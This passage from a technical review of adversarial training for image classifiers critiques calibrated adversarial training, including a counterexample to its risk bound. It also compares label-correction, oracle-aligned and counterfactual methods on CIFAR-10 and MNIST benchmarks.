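This substitute can stop an attack too early or too late. Suppose the classifier's boundary in example B is at 0.3, and an attack moves the input 0.4 to −0.1. The ideal mask value is 0.8, which stops the attack at the reference boundary, 0. Relying on the classifier's label would favour a value of 0.2, which stops the attack at 0.3, before it reaches the points that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier's boundary is at −0.3, an attack on 0.1 should still stop at 0, but the classifier labels points as positive down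 to −0.3, so training still uses a wrongly labelled point.

The weight β₁ determines how much the classifier's label affects the mask. If β₁ is too large, the mask removes most of the attack, and Huang and colleagues found that robustness then falls.

They also show masks for a few MNIST digits, with low values on the strokes and high values on the background. These masks may stop an attack from erasing a stroke, but they leave the background largely unprotected, so an attacker can still turn a 3 into an 8 by adding strokes there.

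### The claimed bound on calibrated risk

Huang and colleagues justify their objective with Theorem 2, which states that

calibrated risk − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R_φ*) + E[ max φ(f(x′)·y) ]

where the maximum again covers only points in the ball with g(x′) = y. R* is the lowest possible standard risk, R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on unattacked inputs, and R_φ* is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate loss into a limit on excess errors. For the hinge loss, φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), it gives 0 when the excess loss is 0.

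Example A contradicts the theorem. Its classifier has a robust risk of 0 and a calibrated risk of 0.15. We can give it the score f(x) = 10(x + 0.4), which is 0 at its boundary of −0.4. The hinge loss is 0 if the label times the score is at least 1. On unattacked inputs this product is at least 6, so R_φ(f), R_φ* and R* are all 0. The table gives the lowest values of the product that an attacker can reach without changing the reference label.

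| Inputs | Worst permitted point | Score there | Label times score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, −2 to −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive, 0.2 to 1.2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Every term on the right of the inequality is therefore 0, so the theorem would imply 0.15 ≤ 0. The restricted maximum leaves out the classifier's errors between −0.4 and 0 because an attacker can reach them only from positive inputs, which have a different reference label.

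The mistake is in the last step of the proof in Huang and colleagues' appendix. The line before it takes the maximum of φ(f(x′)·g(x′)) over the whole ball, which is correct for the hinge loss. In example A, the loss reaches 5 for the inputs from 0.2 to 0.5, so their contribution is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, which is indeed above 0.15. The last step then sets the oracle's label equal to y, which removes every point where the two differ. The maximum over the remaining points can be smaller, so it may no longer be an upper bound.

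Adding P(M) to the right-hand side makes the theorem correct when the labels are noise-free and the loss is at least 1 for every error, as the hinge loss is. If the classifier disagrees with the reference at some point in the ball, either the reference has kept its label at that point, and the restricted maximum includes the loss there, or the reference has changed its label, and the input belongs to M. In example A the corrected bound is exactly 0.15.

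Without P(M), the restricted term is still an upper bound on the standard risk plus the base-classifier risk. The ideal objective is therefore close to that of Suggala and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues also argue informally that their objective moves the classifier's boundary towards the oracle's. In example B it does, because inputs from both classes lie close to the boundary. But in example A, with the same slope of 10, any boundary from −0.4 to −0.1 has a loss of 0, so the objective doesn't move the boundary towards 0. The objective penalises a mistake at a point only if some input with that point's correct label can be perturbed to reach it.

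### The results from 2021

Huang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table includes two versions, one trained on PGD attacks and the other on CW attacks.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD-100 | Under CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.0% | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| TRADES | 82.8% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
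| Calibrated, PGD, β₁ = 0.05 | 84.1% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
| Calibrated, CW, β₁ = 0.05 | 84.2% | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| Calibrated, CW, β₁ = 0.3 | 88.1% | 50.1% | 48.8% |

PGD-100 takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy loss. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, is instead designed to raise the score of some wrong class above that of the correct one. Huang and colleagues used a version that takes PGD steps towards this goal.

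The choice of goal matters because a high cross-entropy loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 on one perturbed image, and no other class more than 0.10. It classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 2.21. On another perturbed image, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so it makes an error with a loss of only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first image and miss the error.

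The version trained with PGD gained 3 percentage points under PGD-100, but the gain disappeared under CW, so this version seems no more robust than standard adversarial training. The version trained with CW did slightly better on ResNet-18, and on a wider network it raised accuracy under CW from 54.2% to 56.0%.

The clearer benefit is in ordinary accuracy, which rises by about 5 points with β₁ = 0.3, while accuracy under the CW attack falls by about 2 points. In a separate experiment, removing the mask clearly lowered ordinary accuracy.

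Huang and colleagues also used Square, an attack that needs only the network's outputs. They write that Square lowered accuracy further than PGD and CW did, and take this as evidence that their network doesn't merely hide useful gradients from attackers. But their tables mostly show higher accuracy under Square than under the other two attacks, with 56.4% for the version trained with PGD. This is better evidence for their conclusion, because an attack without access to gradients should be weaker if the gradients are useful.

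AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, has since become a standard test. Addepalli and colleagues report accuracies under AutoAttack of 48.7% for standard adversarial training and 49.4% for TRADES on ResNet-18, about 2 points below Huang and colleagues' CW results. Their comparison doesn't include calibrated adversarial training. If its accuracy fell by a similar amount, it would be about 48% to 49%, but this is only a guess because the results come from different training runs. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 reached 73.7% at the same perturbation budget, so the other scores are all low by current standards.

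None of these scores measures calibrated risk, because they all use the original label as the correct answer. This is a particular problem for the MNIST networks that Huang and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.4. These networks did better than networks trained with 0.3 under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3. But Tramèr and colleagues found that hand-made changes of up to 0.4 altered people's labels for 88% of digits. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the networks' predictions also changed on such images.

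### Other substitutes for the reference

The next table compares this method with other ways of choosing the correct answer for a perturbed image. The last column describes each method with its intended answer, before any substitution.

| Method | Answer it aims for | Substitute used in training | Errors it would penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | the original label | none needed | sensitivity errors, and correct changes of label |
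| Calibrated adversarial training | the original label, where the oracle keeps it | the classifier's own label | sensitivity errors |
| Self-consistent robust error | the true probability of each label | the original label | sensitivity and invariance errors |
| Oracle-aligned training | a person's label | the classifier's predictions and a perceptual distance | sensitivity and invariance errors |
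| Label correction | the true probability of each label | a previously trained robust network | sensitivity and invariance errors |
| Counterfactual feedback | the label from a person or a more reliable model | none needed | mainly sensitivity errors |

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* compares probabilities instead of single labels. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of showing a cat, and a perturbation lowers this to 60%. The usual training loss still uses the original 90% as the target at the perturbed point, while the self-consistent robust error uses 60%. A classifier that always gives the true probabilities therefore has a self-consistent robust error of 0.

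The paper can't compute this error for real images because the true probabilities are unknown, so it bounds it instead. For any distance between sets of probabilities, let R be the usual robust error and S the self-consistent one. Then

|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C

where C is the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If the distance is 1 when two labels differ and 0 when they match, C is P(M), and the formula gives the same limits on robust and calibrated risk as the earlier comparison of vulnerable inputs. C plays the role of the term that is missing from Huang and colleagues' Theorem 2.

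The lower bound also implies that training can reduce R too far. Once R is below C, any further reduction raises the smallest possible S. In an artificial example where C was about 0.12, S began to rise roughly when R fell below that value. On real data nobody knows C, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training.

In practice, the method keeps the original labels and replaces the KL divergence with a squared difference between probabilities. With standard adversarial training on ResNet-18, this change and a limit on large losses raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.4% to 49.6% and ordinary accuracy from 82.5% to 82.8%. With TRADES, the main gain was in ordinary accuracy, which rose from 81.5% to 83.8%. For testing, the paper assumes that the most likely label never changes inside the ball. This makes P(M) equal to 0, so the paper's robustness scores can't show whether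 the method reduces invariance errors.

### Using the classifier's predictions on larger perturbations

Addepalli and colleagues have a more ambitious aim. They want a classifier to keep its answer if people would still give the image its original label, and to switch to the new label if people would give a different one. They set no target for images that people can't label.

Oracle-aligned training gradually raises the perturbation budget to 16/255. Up to 12/255, it treats the original label as correct. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of attack.

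1. One attack raises the loss while keeping the perturbed image perceptually close to the original. It measures closeness with LPIPS, which compares a network's internal responses to the two images. Training then favours the same prediction for both.
2. The other attack uses a budget of at least 16/255 without this perceptual constraint, then cuts the perturbation down to the current budget. Training favours a weighted average of the classifier's predictions for the original and for the larger perturbation.

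Suppose the classifier gives a picture 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", but 20% and 70% after the larger perturbation. With a weight of 0.8 on the original prediction and 0.2 on the second, the target for the smaller perturbation is 76% "frog" and 18% "deer". Addepalli and colleagues use the predictions on the larger perturbation because attacks on a robust network often make an image resemble another class, so a person may also see a deer when the classifier predicts "deer".

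But this can reinforce the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier still predicts "frog" when the image with the larger perturbation clearly shows a deer, the target remains "frog", and training strengthens the invariance error. The perceptual measure has a similar weakness because it uses an averaged copy of the network being trained.

On a wide network, the method reached 58.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for a strong version of TRADES. At 16/255, it raised accuracy from 30.9% to 35.3% under two attacks that don't use gradients. Addepalli and colleagues chose these attacks because they expect the object to remain recognisable. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 85%.

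On ResNet-18, removing both the perceptual constraint and the mixed targets lowered ordinary accuracy from 80.2% to 77.2%, but raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. By the usual test, the simpler version is more robust at that budget. But if many of the attacked images show a different object, the full method may be closer to human judgement despite its lower score. Settling this would require people to label the attacked images.

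### Correcting the training labels

Dong and colleagues instead replace the copied label with a mixture. They first train a robust network in the ordinary way, then use its probabilities for an attacked image as part of the target for a new network:

target = λ·(the first network's probabilities) + (1 − λ)·(the original label)

They also divide the first network's scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For CIFAR-10, their procedure gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. If the temperature-scaled probabilities for an attacked image of a cat are 60% "cat" and 30% "dog", the target is 68% "cat" and 24% "dog".

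The procedure chooses T and λ to make the probabilities fit attacked validation images as well as possible. The formula requires the correct labels of the attacked images. If the validation set uses copied labels instead, the fit can't show which of the copied labels are wrong.

Dong and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Standard adversarial training peaked at 47.4% but fell to 41.4% by the end. With corrected labels, it peaked at 49.1% and ended at 48.8%, so robust overfitting almost disappeared. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs, measured at the same peak, also rose from 82.7% to 84.3%.

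Their theoretical case for trusting the first network is weaker. They prove that its probabilities are close to the true ones if a small number of balls can cover the training inputs. Photographs are usually so far apart that almost every one would need its own ball if the balls were the size of the attack budget. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the bound on the difference is then more than 4, which is uninformative because the distance they use never exceeds 1. Larger balls reduce the number needed but increase another part of the bound.

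The improvement may also have other causes. *Soften to Defend* (2024), which refines labels during adversarial training, points out that CIFAR-10 already contains mistakes such as a dog labelled "cat". Softer targets may reduce the harm from those mistakes even if no attack changes a label. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that modifying labels improves both overall robustness and its balance with accuracy. But according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), researchers still lack a unified explanation of why smoothed labels help.

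"Label correction" can also mean correcting the prediction for an attacked image. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, attack the image again to move it back across the classifier's boundary, then use the new prediction. This needs no extra training. It works well for barely visible attacks that end just beyond the boundary, but less well for attacks that end farther away. The goal is to recover the label the image had before the attack, so the method addresses robust risk.

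### Asking for labels during training

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) returns to querying a reference directly, to stop a classifier from relying on misleading patterns in its training data. The method generates counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the classifier's prediction, and shows them to a teacher, either a person or a model trained on data without the misleading pattern. When the teacher is a model, the method adds an image to the training data if the teacher disagrees with the classifier's new prediction and discards it otherwise.

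This resembles the local equivalence queries in learning theory, except that the counterfactuals need not lie in a fixed ball around the original.

The method also starts from changes in the classifier's prediction, so it is best suited to finding sensitivity errors. To find invariance errors, the teacher would need to be given altered images on which the classifier's prediction stayed the same. The digit attacks of Tramèr and colleagues could supply such images, and the teacher could discard the many whose correct label hadn't changed.
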